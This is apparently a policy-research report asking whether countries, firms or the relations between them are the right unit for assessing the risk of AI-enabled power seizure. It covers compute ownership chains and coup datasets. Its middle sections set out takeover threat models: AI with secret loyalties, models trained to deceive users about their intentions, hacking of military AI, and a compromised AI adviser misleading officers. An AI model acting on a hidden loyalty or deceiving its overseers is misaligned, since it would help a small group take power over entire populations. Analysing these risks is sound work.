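# Whether the Nation-State Is the Right Unit for Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Power Seizure

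## What is being assessed and what a unit of analysis does

An AI-enabled power seizure is the illegitimate taking of control over one or more states by a small group that relies on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to do it. The group might be a circle of army officers, a president with a few aides, or the executives of a technology company. Anyone assessing the risk must first decide what to assess. Researchers who study coups and the decline of democracies usually score countries, for which they have long series of data. But a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI, and the machines that run it may be in one country, belong to a firm from a second and serve a customer in a third. A score for any one of those countries may not describe the danger.

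YTL, a Malaysian company, owns a data centre in Johor, the Malaysian state that faces Singapore. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips there for Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore. In November 2026 the US government put both firms and five related ones on a trade blacklist, and Malaysia's investment authority prepared to advise every data-centre operator in the country not to host them, lease them space or serve them. YTL dismisses the New York Times report. It told The Straits Times, in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, that it houses equipment for many customers under arrangements that comply with Malaysian and American rules.

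A larger arrangement of the same kind has drawn less dispute. The Decoder, in *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, plans to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Malaysia. The US government bars the export of these chips to China. Aolani Cloud, a company with Singaporean backing and a Cayman Islands holding company, would own and operate the machines. Nvidia raised no objection. Tom's Hardware explains in *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* that the American rules then in force mainly governed where the hardware went, not who used its computing power. By November the US government was also restricting remote access, so the legal position of such a cluster could change within a year even if the chips stayed where they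 were.

It is unclear which country's risk score should include the 36,000 chips. Malaysia could cut their power, the user is in China, some of the investors are in Singapore, and the US government decides who may buy the hardware. A ranking that counted chips by location would assign all of them to Malaysia, even though its officials might never run a model on one.

Compute is the specialised computing power that developers need to train and run AI models. To compare fleets of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total rated speed. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. It may own its data centres or rent them from a hyperscaler, one of the few companies with very large fleets of data centres (in this report, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle).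 Cloud companies sell their services by cloud region, a cluster of connected data centres that customers see as one location. The operator of a data centre is the company that runs it or sells cloud services from it, and need not be its owner, its user or a local firm.

Together these parties form a chain of control, which consists of everyone who can direct, alter or shut off an AI system: the chip supplier, the host state, the operator, the developer, the customer and the governments over each. A government can exercise authority over a link outside its territory if it has a jurisdictional hook, meaning a legal basis such as a company's nationality. American authority can extend to operators in Malaysia, for example, and the country's trade minister has said that those not prepared to comply with US rules should not operate there, The Straits Times reported.

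### Three forms of seizure

The political scientists Powell and Thyne (2011) define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other elites inside the state apparatus to unseat the sitting executive. They count it as successful once the perpetrators have held power for seven days.

Incumbents can also dismantle the checks on their own power, usually more slowly and often by legal means. Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* finds that open-ended coups have declined since the Cold War while "executive aggrandizement", in which elected leaders concentrate power piece by piece, has increased.

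In the remaining form, a private group builds up an armed force. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a hypothetical chief executive whose robot workforce manufactures an army of small drones. Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup excludes this form because the perpetrators hold no post in the state, but some other definitions count civilian groups and even mercenaries as possible perpetrators.

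Definitions affect the choice of what to score. The standard definition of a coup places every perpetrator inside a state, so a researcher who starts from it will find the state a satisfactory unit.

### Four questions inside one number

The unit of analysis is what an assessment scores and compares, such as a country, a company, or a relation between them. *“Level of Analysis” and “Unit of Analysis”* (2007) distinguishes the unit, which is what one studies, from the level, which is how and in what context one studies it. Scholars often confuse the two. For instance, one can study a single company through its board's decisions or through its place in a world market.

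When the unit of analysis is a country, a single score has to cover four things: who would seize power, where their AI capability would come from, whose institutions they would overthrow, and who could prevent it. In a traditional military coup, these mostly lie within the same country. Army officers use the army's weapons to overthrow their own government, and other officers or crowds in the capital may stop them.

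Suppose instead that a group of colonels plans its coup with a model that an American company trained and serves from a cloud region in a neighbouring country. The actors and the victims still share a country, but the capability comes from abroad, and one of the easiest ways to stop the colonels is for the company to close their account. A high risk score for the colonels' country would be correct, but it would not lead anyone to check the account. If the colonels used an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone with enough hardware can run it), there would be no account to close, and prevention would depend on whoever controlled the hardware or the barracks.

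Now suppose the actor is an executive who runs an American frontier developer. All four answers point to the United States, so the country score at least identifies the right place. But the same score would also have to cover a president who uses the same models to dismantle the courts, and the two dangers call for different precautions. Judges and legislators who can refuse orders are a precaution against the president, but the precaution against the executive is to give outsiders access to the company's systems. This is partly because of the risk of secret loyalty, a hidden disposition of an AI system to serve a particular person or group against its stated purpose, which a developer could build in long before any ministry bought the product. A measure of judicial independence captures neither this risk nor the related one of exclusive access, where a few people can use AI capabilities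 that are unavailable to anyone able to check them.

The victims of a power seizure can also live outside the country where it happens. Forethought argues that a coup in the country at the frontier of AI might let its leaders dominate other countries too. If so, a small democracy with excellent courts and no AI industry is exposed to a seizure that happens entirely abroad, and indicators of its own institutions would not measure that risk.

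### Why the state became the usual unit

A state combines a territory, a population, a body of law and command of armed force, which makes it a convenient unit for most purposes. Nearly every inhabited area is under exactly one government, so an assessor who goes country by country leaves few people out and counts few twice. The assessor can also address recommendations to each country's government. Whoever seized the capital of a twentieth-century state usually gained control of its army, law and tax base too, which were much of what made states worth seizing.

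Singer (1961) argued in *The Level-of-Analysis Problem in International Relations* that convenience alone is a weak reason for choosing a unit of analysis. He complained that his colleagues moved between individuals, pressure groups, nations and the whole international system as the needs of the moment required, and that most had settled on the nation as their "most comfortable resting place". He held that scholars must ask how each option affects a model's ability to describe, explain and predict, rather than rely on habit or familiarity.

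Singer compared choosing a unit of analysis to map-making. The Mercator projection increasingly distorts distance and direction away from the equator, while the polar gnomonic projection does so towards it. Both are still useful, and the map-maker's job is to put the distortion where it does least harm. Where accurate description and valid explanation conflict, Singer gave priority to explanation. He also thought that prediction demands less of a model than explanation does, since any layman can predict that a car will speed up when the driver presses the accelerator. Similarly, country scores based on national indicators might predict coups quite well without explaining how a seizure that depends on AI would come about or what would interrupt it.

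He added that researchers may use different levels in different studies but may not shift between levels within a study, because statements about a system and statements about its parts need different kinds of verification and cannot be added together. It is easy to break this rule with a composite index, a single score made by rescaling, weighting and combining many indicators. An index that adds the chips on a country's soil to the market value of the AI companies incorporated there and the strength of its courts mixes a fact about territory, a fact about corporate nationality and a fact about institutions. The sum looks like a property of the country, but it is hard to say what it measures.

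In *The Territorial Trap*, the geographer Agnew (1994) argued that theorists of international relations assume that states are fixed units of sovereign space, that domestic and foreign affairs are opposites, and that the state is the container of society. The trap arises when the first assumption is combined with either of the others. These assumptions took hold partly because the state supplied a territorial unit for collecting statistics, and census categories became the working categories of social science. Kadercan (2024), in *Explaining the territorial trap*, counts the article among the most influential on the geographical assumptions of international relations.

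Agnew's best illustration uses trade balances. Measured by territory, the United States had a trade deficit of $144 billion in 1986. Including the business of American-owned companies abroad and of foreign firms in the United States turns that deficit into a surplus of $77 billion. Japan's two balances were much closer together. This difference between the countries matters more for rankings than the size of the American correction, because an error can change the order only if it is larger for some countries than for others. Compute may well resemble American trade, with a wide gap between what is located in a country and what its firms control.

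He also recalled Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. The Iraqi army took the territory but could not reach much of Kuwait's wealth, which was in foreign assets and bank accounts. A junta that captured a data centre would presumably do somewhat better, since it would at least have the chips, but the capture would not give it the developer's staff, the next version of the model or a licence to buy replacement parts.

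Agnew did not think any of this made the state obsolete. He thought powerful states kept considerable leverage over investment, and that state and society do coincide under particular historical conditions. He objected to treating that coincidence as permanent, and later restated the objection as a complaint that the fixation on territory leaves out networks and flows. The empirical question for AI is in which countries the actor, the capability, the victims and those who could prevent a seizure still coincide.

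### Two proposals and five tests

There are two main proposals for assessing the risk. A cross-national ranking scores many countries on the same indicators and orders them, usually by a composite index. A focused assessment studies a few AI-leading states and firms in detail, without ranking countries worldwide.

These proposals differ in breadth and usually also in unit, but the two choices are separate, since one could rank companies or write a long study of a single country. In practice, the more cases an assessment covers, the less detail it can give on each. Singer cites a critic of one elaborate model of foreign-policy decisions, who pointed out that no single researcher could handle all its variables and expect to finish more than a very few comparative studies in a lifetime. A focused assessment that traces every link in the chain of control will face the same limit.

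Having to apply the same indicators to every country also gives some protection against national bias. Singer observed that scholars who study nations one by one tend to find virtues in their own and vices in the current adversary. An American team that examined only the United States and China would be open to this bias.

Five tests are useful for judging a unit, whichever proposal it serves.

1. It should cover those who could act. A list of countries takes in presidents and generals. It takes in company executives only if the assessor assigns each firm to a state, and a firm like Aolani, with its Cayman holding company and Malaysian machines, has no obvious one.

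2. It should cover those who would suffer. Countries do well here, because it is states that people seize and citizens who live under the result. A scorecard of companies contains no parliaments and no voters.

3. It should tell cases apart. If fifty governments rent the same models on the same terms, a ranking of their access to AI will order them by noise. Singer warned that a focus on nations encourages an exaggeration of the differences among them.

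4. Researchers must be able to measure it. Asked about the American blacklist, the Johor official responsible for investment was unsure how much of the state's computing capacity barred firms were leasing, The Straits Times reports. Tom's Hardware found it unclear who was paying for Aolani's expansion, from roughly $100 million of hardware to a cluster worth about $2.5 billion.

5. It should point to someone able to respond. Malaysia can warn its operators, and the United States can cut off the supply of chips, as it threatened to do in 2024 when it made the Emirati company G42 sell its stakes in Chinese firms, an episode that The Decoder recalls. A score that names only the host country misses the second of these powers.

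No unit is likely to pass all five tests. The tests also conflict, especially the first and the fourth, because national statistics are plentiful while the facts about who can command a given cluster are often commercial secrets. Singer's preference for explanation over descriptive accuracy suggests that a rough estimate of who can use the machines in Johor would be more useful to an assessor than an exact count of them, provided somebody can supply the estimate.

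## Threat models of who could seize power, with whose AI and over whom

Nobody has yet seized a state by means that depend on advanced AI. The threat models are arguments about how someone might do it, and they assume technology that did not exist at the time of writing. The most detailed is an April 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, an Oxford research centre. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence, and that can operate robots good enough to replace soldiers. They note that several heads of AI companies expected something like this within about ten years. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave much later median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what humans can), between 2047 and 2116 depending on the definition.

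The report considers leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely perpetrators. It makes no claim about how many of them would try to seize power, and it considers the most plausible cases to be those in which the person at first wants much less than control of a country. It uses the term "projects" because a government programme might come to develop the leading AI instead of a company, so a project's leader could be a private executive or a public official.

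### What advanced AI would change

Rulers currently depend on soldiers who can refuse to fire, civil servants who can stall and workers who can strike. Forethought's first risk factor is singular loyalty, meaning AI systems that replace these people and openly obey one person or a small group. Even leaders with no coup in mind would have ordinary reasons to want such systems. It is also hard to specify what the systems should do instead, because laws, instructions and moral norms conflict, and the authorities may disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis. In one scenario, an army threatened by a rival power hurriedly buys robot soldiers whose developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority.

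In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson told Filan that the US Constitution is clearly meant to limit the president's control of the military. But its drafters did not foresee robots, and he could not be confident that a line-by-line reading would forbid a robot army loyal to the president. Loyalty from a tenth of the army might be enough if the rest did nothing during the crisis. Most of the facts that matter here are about the state: who commands its forces, how it buys equipment, and whether its legislature can attach conditions.

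A secret loyalty would avoid this public argument because the public would not know it existed. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI project is most likely to arrange one, though an official, a senior employee or a foreign government might also do so. The danger increases once AI systems do most of the work of developing their successors, because a hidden loyalty could then pass from one generation of models to the next, and into military equipment that contractors designed with the models' help. By 2025 researchers had trained models to deceive users about their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. Later systems might deceive more skillfully, and auditors might have much weaker AI than the company they inspect, though Forethought accepts that detection will improve too. Assessing this risk factor requires facts about a firm, which may date from before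 any government became its customer.

Exclusive access could arise if the number of frontier projects fell or if fewer people had access within each one. The number of projects may fall because costs are rising. According to the report, the cost of developing a frontier model grows 2.5-fold a year, while the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold. Groups with less money can therefore often reproduce a frontier model within a year or two, but fewer and fewer can afford to build the next one. A delay of that length might matter much more if AI took over AI research. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that software improvements alone would deliver three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after full automation. A government might also merge the leading projects into one for security reasons. The report cites American calls for a Manhattan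 Project for AI, including one from a congressional commission.

The paper also reports opposing evidence, which it judges weaker. In one dataset of the models that cost the most to train, four groups account for all the models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty groups appear after that. Theft of models or rising profits could increase the number further.

The leaders of an AI project may restrict dangerous capabilities to a few employees while exempting themselves from the restrictions. Once AI can do the research, they may not need those employees. An assessor who only counts developers would miss this risk. Forethought considers a country with five equally strong developers safer than a country with one, because rivals can audit each other and the army need not depend on a single supplier. But if the chief executive of each firm can use its best model without supervision, the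 country also has five people who could misuse one.

Risk factors in the state and in firms can reinforce each other. In another scenario, the US government centralises AI development and appoints a scientist to lead the project. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, has them build secret loyalties into all later systems, and eventually uses the army's robots against the president. He remains a public official, but he gains power in the way Forethought otherwise expects a company executive to. The useful information for an assessor would be who supervised him, whether the case was classified under the United States or under the project.

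### Paths to a seizure

Forethought describes four paths that use military AI and two that follow older patterns.

In the simplest threat model, which needs no secrecy, a head of state gets the armed forces to adopt AI systems that give too much weight to his orders, and later gives an illegal order. Legislators, procurement officials and the suppliers could all object before the systems are in service, but perhaps nobody could afterwards. Apart from the suppliers' terms of sale, nearly everything an assessor would want to know concerns one country.

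If the military systems have a secret loyalty, the perpetrator can be outside the chain of command. The government that bought the equipment is the victim, and the people best placed to help it are the developer's employees, outside auditors and rival developers. Davidson told Filan that the attempt might fail because a real army would use hundreds of different AI systems for different equipment, and one person might find it too difficult to control them all secretly while contractors and the military reviewed the designs. The company would also risk being exposed by a better test years later, he said. A president who publicly demands loyal systems would not face either problem.

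Filan also objected that an executive who can make an AI hide its true loyalty from everyone else should worry that it is hiding something from him. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could run stricter tests than outsiders can. But he accepted that a company worried about misaligned AI would hesitate to push its systems into the military, which would make a coup harder.

Seizing power by hacking military systems requires that autonomous weapons already be in wide use and that the attacker's AI be far better than the defenders', but it doesn't require any influence over how the systems were designed. In Forethought's scenario, the attacker is a president who disables part of his own army and uses the rest to impose martial law, but an executive or a foreigner could have the same capability. The army is most exposed if a single AI project designed most of its equipment, since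 the same flaw might then recur throughout. The danger therefore depends on the attacker's access to AI relative to the defenders'.

Someone could also build a force in secret, even where the army has bought no autonomous weapons. An official might divert a procurement programme to equip a personal guard. An executive would more likely acquire broad industrial capacity first and convert it to military use when the government challenged him. Davidson told Filan that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own products to stage a coup. He explained that manufacturers need soldiers to use the weapons and would have to collude with their competitors, but argued that AI could remove both obstacles.

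The two older patterns are the executive coup, in which an incumbent removes the checks on his power, and the military coup. AI could help an incumbent plan his campaigns and watch his opponents, and could do the work of officials who would have refused. It may also weaken his reasons to keep citizens content. The underlying concern in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) is that small groups would no longer rely on people to take part in the economy and the armed forces. Davidson says in the interview that a country's competitiveness would then stop depending on healthy and empowered citizens. Forethought compares this to the resource curse, the tendency of governments that get their revenue from oil or minerals to become less accountable because they need less from taxpayers.

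In the military coup scenario, most officers have come to use the same AI adviser, from an outside company, because it is better than the alternatives. A few conspirators hack it so that it tells everyone the coup already has the army's support. Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh to explain why this might work: soldiers want to avoid fighting each other, so they side with whoever they expect to win. A shared adviser could let the conspirators change the whole army's expectations at once.

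The last column of this table and some of the entries on who could intervene are inferences from Forethought's scenarios. Forethought does not sort its paths by unit of analysis.

| Path | Who acts | Source of the AI | Who or what falls | Who could stop it | Natural unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed military command structure | Head of state or senior officer | The army's suppliers | Legislature, courts, lawful command | Legislators, procurement officials, suppliers | State |
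| Secret loyalty in military AI | Executive of a leading AI project | The executive's own project, perhaps through contractors | The government that buys the equipment | Employees, auditors, rival developers | Firm |
| Hacking of military AI | Anyone with far better cyber capabilities | A frontier developer or government project | Command of the army, then the government | Defenders with comparable AI | Relation between attacker's and defenders' access |
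| Secret build-out by an official | Head of state or senior officer | A military research programme | Rival forces, legislature | Auditors of military spending, legislators | State |
| Secret build-out by an executive | Head of a near-monopoly in AI | The executive's own company | The government where the company operates | Competition authorities, legislators, the army | Firm |
| Executive coup | Head of state | A government project or outside developers | Courts, legislature, free elections | Judges, opposition parties, developers | State |
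| Military coup through a shared AI adviser | A group of officers | An outside supplier | Civilian government | Other officers, the supplier, rival advisers | Relation between army and supplier |

Another threat model, considered but left out of the analysis, is a company that grows until it owns most of a country's resources. Such a company might never break a law. If its conduct were legitimate throughout, its rise would also fall outside the definition of an AI-enabled power seizure, although the result might be much the same for citizens.

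### The case for the state, and the reply

Whatever path they take, the perpetrators end up trying to control armies, courts and public offices, which are national institutions. Even the executive with the drones has to announce that he is acting head of state, because the rest of society relies on existing offices to know whom to obey. Owning a data centre gives him no recognised authority to collect taxes or command a police force. On this view, the firm is a source of weapons, like a foreign arms dealer, and an assessor should concentrate on the institutions those weapons would be used against.

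In Davidson's account, the risk also varies greatly between countries. He told Filan that autocracies such as China and Russia are at very large risk of an executive coup, since their rulers have already completed at least half the steps. Coups are very rare in robust democracies. Most of the risk may come from the paths for which the state is the natural unit, because an incumbent can act openly while a company must hide what it is doing. Davidson did not go that far, and saw considerations on both sides. If most of the risk does come from those paths, the table overstates the importance of firms, since it gives each path one row regardless of how likely it is.

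The state is also the only party that can stop some of the others. A legislature can require audits, a court can break up a monopoly and a government can send in the police, whereas no AI company has comparable powers over a president.

A score based on the strength of a country's institutions would look reassuring until quite late, because the decisive preparation may happen inside a firm before those institutions visibly come under strain. For secret loyalties, Forethought thinks the crucial moment may come long before the military buys any AI systems. Legal action may also be too slow. An antitrust case can take years, and if Davidson's estimate is right, a developer might make three years of progress in four months.

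Companies may also have been behind coups abroad. Davidson gave Filan the example of the original "banana republic", where an American fruit company arranged a military coup in a poor country to serve its own interests. He thinks such cases are rare, but they show that a company can be behind a coup in a country where it is not based. Indicators of that country's politics would at best show that its government was easy to overthrow.

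Country rankings also handle shared risks poorly. Suppose ten armies buy autonomous systems from one developer whose models contain a secret loyalty. If one army's systems are compromised, the others' probably are too, however good their countries' courts are. An assessor who scores the ten countries separately would probably miss the fault, or else count it ten times.

Someone who defends the state as the unit of assessment could answer that every developer is under some government, so assessing the United States would include American firms and their chief executives. This works fairly well for the United States and China, but it captures little of the risk to people in other countries, which depends on events in those two.

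### From one capital to the rest of the world

This exposure could be extreme if, as Forethought argues, the leaders of a coup in the country that leads in AI could go on to dominate other countries. That country is now the United States and might later be China. Its new rulers could use new weapons, prevent other countries from developing powerful AI, or grow their economy faster. Someone who wanted power over the world would therefore have reason to start with a coup in the leading country.

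Davidson examined the economic route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. Under ordinary exponential growth, if the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same rate, it remains eight times as large. But if AI can do both mental and physical work, a country can spend its output on more labour, which produces more output, and growth may accelerate. He models this as

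Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's initial output, t is time and k is a constant that is the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so larger economies grow faster. The formula reaches infinity when t = 1/(kY₀). By then, a country that began at half the leader's size has merely doubled. No real economy would get to infinity, and Davidson expects growth to end at the limits of technology, but well before that the leader could produce more than 99% of the world's output. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

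The argument also needs several other assumptions, including that the leader starts with more than half of world output. Otherwise, the remaining countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The calculation presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's, since eight times a quarter would exceed total world output. That ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving an American share of 73%. Much of the argument depends on this single historical precedent.

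The leading country must also be able to do without its trading partners, or at least threaten to. No country can make advanced chips alone, and Davidson imagines the United States having to rediscover the expertise of ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines. He thinks a country might accept a sharp temporary loss of output if growth were fast enough to recover the loss soon.

Davidson finds the spread of technology a more serious obstacle. Other countries can copy what the leader discovers, and American companies would compete to sell it to them because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. He expects that American AI would instruct German workers in German factories, which would then have the new machines. To prevent this, a government would have to block sales that made its own country richer. He doubts that the United States is coordinated enough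 to do it, or that Americans would want to exclude other democracies.

A coup could change that, since a small group with obedient AI throughout the government could forbid the sales and ignore the objections. In Davidson's account, the coup may both capture a temporary lead and turn it into domination, because it removes the domestic interests that would otherwise have given the lead away.

The declared policy of the United States points in the other direction, at least on exports. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, in which some economies pulled away from the rest, and describes an effort to secure American dominance partly by exporting technology. Exporting chips and machines helps other countries catch up, but exporting access to models that stay on American servers may not, and could make those countries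 more dependent on American AI.

One reader who commented on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* thought Davidson had overrated the obstacle. The reader argued that once AI systems do the research, there are no human employees to leak secrets or spy, so even a small nation with a head start of months or years could outgrow everyone else, as long as nobody attacked it or imposed a severe embargo. If this is right, we couldn't identify the dangerous country from its current output or population.

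That proviso about attack is important, and Davidson's essay deliberately sets military intervention aside. Rival powers with nuclear weapons would have a strong motive to intervene before they became irrelevant. An online commenter on Forethought's report also observed that a coup would end the AI race within one country but not necessarily between countries. The whole sequence succeeds only if the coup works, the country's lead survives the disruption, its output exceeds everyone else's, the new rulers stop the technology from spreading, and nobody stops them by force. A reader who gave each condition a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the sequence about 17%. This figure is only illustrative, but a much lower probability would still matter because nearly everyone in the world is a potential victim.

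Davidson also asks whether a company could do the same without a state, and finds it unlikely but "strikingly plausible". The company would need a monopoly on frontier AI and then more than half of the world's physical capital, which he values at roughly $400 trillion. Starting with $1 trillion, it would have to double its holdings every month for nine months to reach $512 trillion. He first estimated that capital would take about a year to double after AGI, which is too slow for this, but later added that faster doubling was more plausible if AI had already improved itself a great deal by then. A company would be better coordinated than a country and so less likely to sell its advantage. But its own government would have to let it acquire the means to overthrow that government.

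Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* counts 193 countries without a frontier developer to tax and regulate, and argues that they face the biggest risks to their welfare and security, even if the AI built in San Francisco is safe. If a ranking scored each of these countries on this danger, the scores would mainly reflect how well each could resist, since the probability of a seizure in Washington or Beijing is the same for all of them.

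### After Claude Mythos

In April 2026 the American frontier developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for public release. Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to the summary in *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a post published in May by the LessWrong user callumzc. Anthropic gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first.

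The post mainly claims that such a model reduces the number of people a plot requires. A small group that could disable important infrastructure at the right moment might not need overwhelming force. Mythos was the first model to make Forethought's hacking path feel like a near-term threat to callumzc. This goes further than the evidence, because the path requires both superior hacking and fully autonomous weapons in wide use, and Mythos is relevant only to the hacking. A commenter who claimed experience as a hacker also pointed out that motivated people in their twenties can already break into important systems with ordinary tools. They added that such attacks seldom depend on a newly discovered vulnerability, and that a publicly known one is often enough.

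The post is more persuasive about who decides who gets access. A private company used its own criteria, without democratic accountability, to choose which organisations could prepare for a threat to states. According to the post, the company behaved responsibly, but control of access is still the nearer danger. Governments may come to see access to such models as a matter of sovereignty, and plotters may try to pressure, co-opt or infiltrate whoever controls that access. The same reply argued that this pressure grows while the model remains exclusive, and compared the model to a radio station in Libya in 1969, the year of Muammar Gaddafi's coup. A developer may therefore be a target as well as a possible perpetrator, and a national indicator of military loyalty would not cover an attempt to capture the developer.

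Another reply suggested that the most exposed countries would be those with weak state capacity, weak civilian control of the army, and digital infrastructure that depends on a few critical points, possibly foreign ones. The respondent could not name the countries but was sure that their governments had no relationship with the frontier developers. State capacity and civilian control are familiar national indicators. Dependence on foreign systems and the lack of a relationship with a developer concern links between a country and a firm, and an assessor would have to collect data on them separately.

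callumzc later asked whether developers should distribute access first in ways that defend democratic regimes. A developer that adopted this rule would have to decide which governments qualify, and would probably turn to the country indices that political scientists already publish.

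## The statistical record of coups and what country data capture

Political scientists keep lists of coups, which they use to forecast future ones, and they score how democratic each country is. A developer that wanted to give defensive AI to democracies first, and keep it away from likely coup plotters, could use both kinds of country data.

### How researchers build a table of coups

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, merged 14 earlier datasets and found 2,141 possible coups. They checked these against newspapers and other records, removed duplicates and dropped any that did not fit their definition. That left 457 attempts, 227 of them successful, in 94 states.

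Powell and Thyne define coups as having perpetrators inside the state apparatus, so they excluded 153 episodes of rebel fighting, 43 popular protests and 18 efforts by foreign governments or mercenaries. They also excluded 52 self-coups, in which a sitting leader takes unconstitutional powers. These exclusions are sensible in a study of coups, since revolutions and coups probably have different causes. But they remove the kind of seizure that Davidson thinks most likely in China and Russia.

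Powell and Thyne's list is still changing. They tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced substantial revisions for the following weeks. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) reports 112 attempts and 111 successful coups in Africa since 1950. The 112 must be failed attempts only, since about 82 African attempts had already failed by 2010.

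The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, has a longer list, with 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026. Of these, 472 succeeded, 408 failed and 281 never got beyond conspiracy. The list is longer partly because it includes conspiracies, but the Cline Center also defines coups more broadly, and in 2025 it added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded. The choice of list may therefore change the recorded coup history of some countries.

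Powell and Thyne also assign each event to a country, using the country codes of Gleditsch and Ward, two political scientists who maintain a list of independent states. According to Our World in Data's *Sovereign state*, Gleditsch and Ward count a country as sovereign if it administers a territory relatively autonomously and both local actors and other states consider it independent. The list begins in 1816, and *gwstates*, a version for statistical software, flags microstates with fewer than 250,000 people.

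The codebook by Powell and Thyne offers a table for statistical work, with one row for each country and year. A row contains a 0 if nobody attempted a coup, a 1 if an attempt failed and a 2 if one succeeded. Each row has room for four attempts, because there had never been more than four in one country in a year. Researchers can then add other facts about each country and year, such as the country's income or type of government, and estimate which of them tend to accompany coups.

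A company can't be a case in this table. It has no row because it isn't on the list of states, and its executives aren't part of a state apparatus, so nothing they do on their own can count as an attempt. A researcher can at most add a column that treats the company as a trait of a country, such as the share of the country's exports that one foreign firm controls. Companies are missing from the results because of this design, so their absence isn't evidence that they don't seize power.

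Coup data can also be organized by leader instead of by country. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) presents a dataset of the people who led coups between 1950 and 2020. Soldiers led most of these coups, and civilians led a small number. But the dataset includes only people who led a coup, so, like country data, it depends on how a coup is defined.

### A forecast for 161 countries

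*Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?* (Ward and Beger, 2017) combines the coups in Powell and Thyne's data with information from 1960 onwards about each country's leader (how long they had been in power and whether they gained it democratically), type of government and armed conflicts. It also includes income, economic growth, population, infant mortality, food and oil prices, internet access and mobile phone ownership.

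Researchers used a small number of statistical models to find patterns in past coups. They estimated each country's risks of a successful coup and of a failed attempt separately, then combined the two. Turkey, for example, had an estimated 4% chance of a successful coup in 2017 and a 6% chance of a failed one, or about 10% for any attempt. Burundi had the highest estimated risk, at 12%.

Ward and Beger expected about five coup attempts across all 161 countries. They thought this was probably too many, because the models relied heavily on data from decades with five to ten attempts a year, while the average since 2001 had been two to four.

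Ward and Beger tested their models by giving them data up to a certain year and having them forecast the next one. The Turkish coup attempt of July 2016 was the obvious test. The forecast for that year ranked Turkey 26th for risk of any coup attempt and 11th for risk of a failed one, although the forecast for 2015 had not rated it as high risk. Ward and Beger were fairly confident in their ranking, but their article illustrates its accuracy with cases like this one and gives no overall error rate.

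The percentage of correct forecasts is not a very useful measure, because if five of 161 countries have a coup attempt, someone who predicts that no country will have one is right about 97% of them. A more informative test is whether the attempts happen in countries near the top of the ranking. Turkey's 26th place would have helped an analyst choose which countries to study, but it would have given the Turkish government little reason to expect a coup that summer.

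The United States ranked 103rd, with a risk of about 2%. Ward and Beger acknowledged that this might seem high and attributed it to infant mortality, which is higher there than in other developed countries. Infant mortality is a reasonable sign of a weak state in a worldwide comparison, but reducing it seems unlikely to lower the risk of an American coup. As Singer's distinction allows, a model can predict fairly well without explaining the outcome.

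The Turkish case also shows how a company can matter without appearing in the data. President Erdoğan's first public message during the coup attempt reached the broadcaster CNN Türk through FaceTime, Apple's video service. Ward and Beger call the message crucial. Their data included how many Turks had phones but not which companies ran the services on those phones.

### A student model with data to 2024

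The London School of Economics' *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?* presents a more recent model, described by four master's students. The model covers 150 countries between 1980 and 2024 and uses coup data from the Cline Center. The paper summarizes a degree project, largely for investors and policymakers, and does not report the model's overall accuracy. It is mainly useful for showing which national traits still stand out in current data.

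Military influence in government was the strongest predictor, more than six times as important as the next variable. Predicted risk was about 10 percentage points higher in countries that had had a coup in the previous five years. It was also higher where electoral competition had declined, especially in regimes between democracy and autocracy. The students suggest that these regimes have neither the legitimacy that protects democracies nor the repression that protects autocrats.

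According to the London School of Economics summary, over 90% of coups happened under non-democratic governments. The difference in coup rates between these governments and democracies depends on how common each was. If half of all country-years were democratic, coups were more than nine times as frequent under non-democratic governments. If a third were democratic, coups were more than four and a half times as frequent under non-democratic governments.

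The evidence on income is weaker. Ward and Beger included income among their inputs, but the students found that economic growth, inflation and poverty predicted little on their own. Rising poverty seemed to matter mainly in the in-between regimes, perhaps because their governments could no longer afford to pay the army and other supporters.

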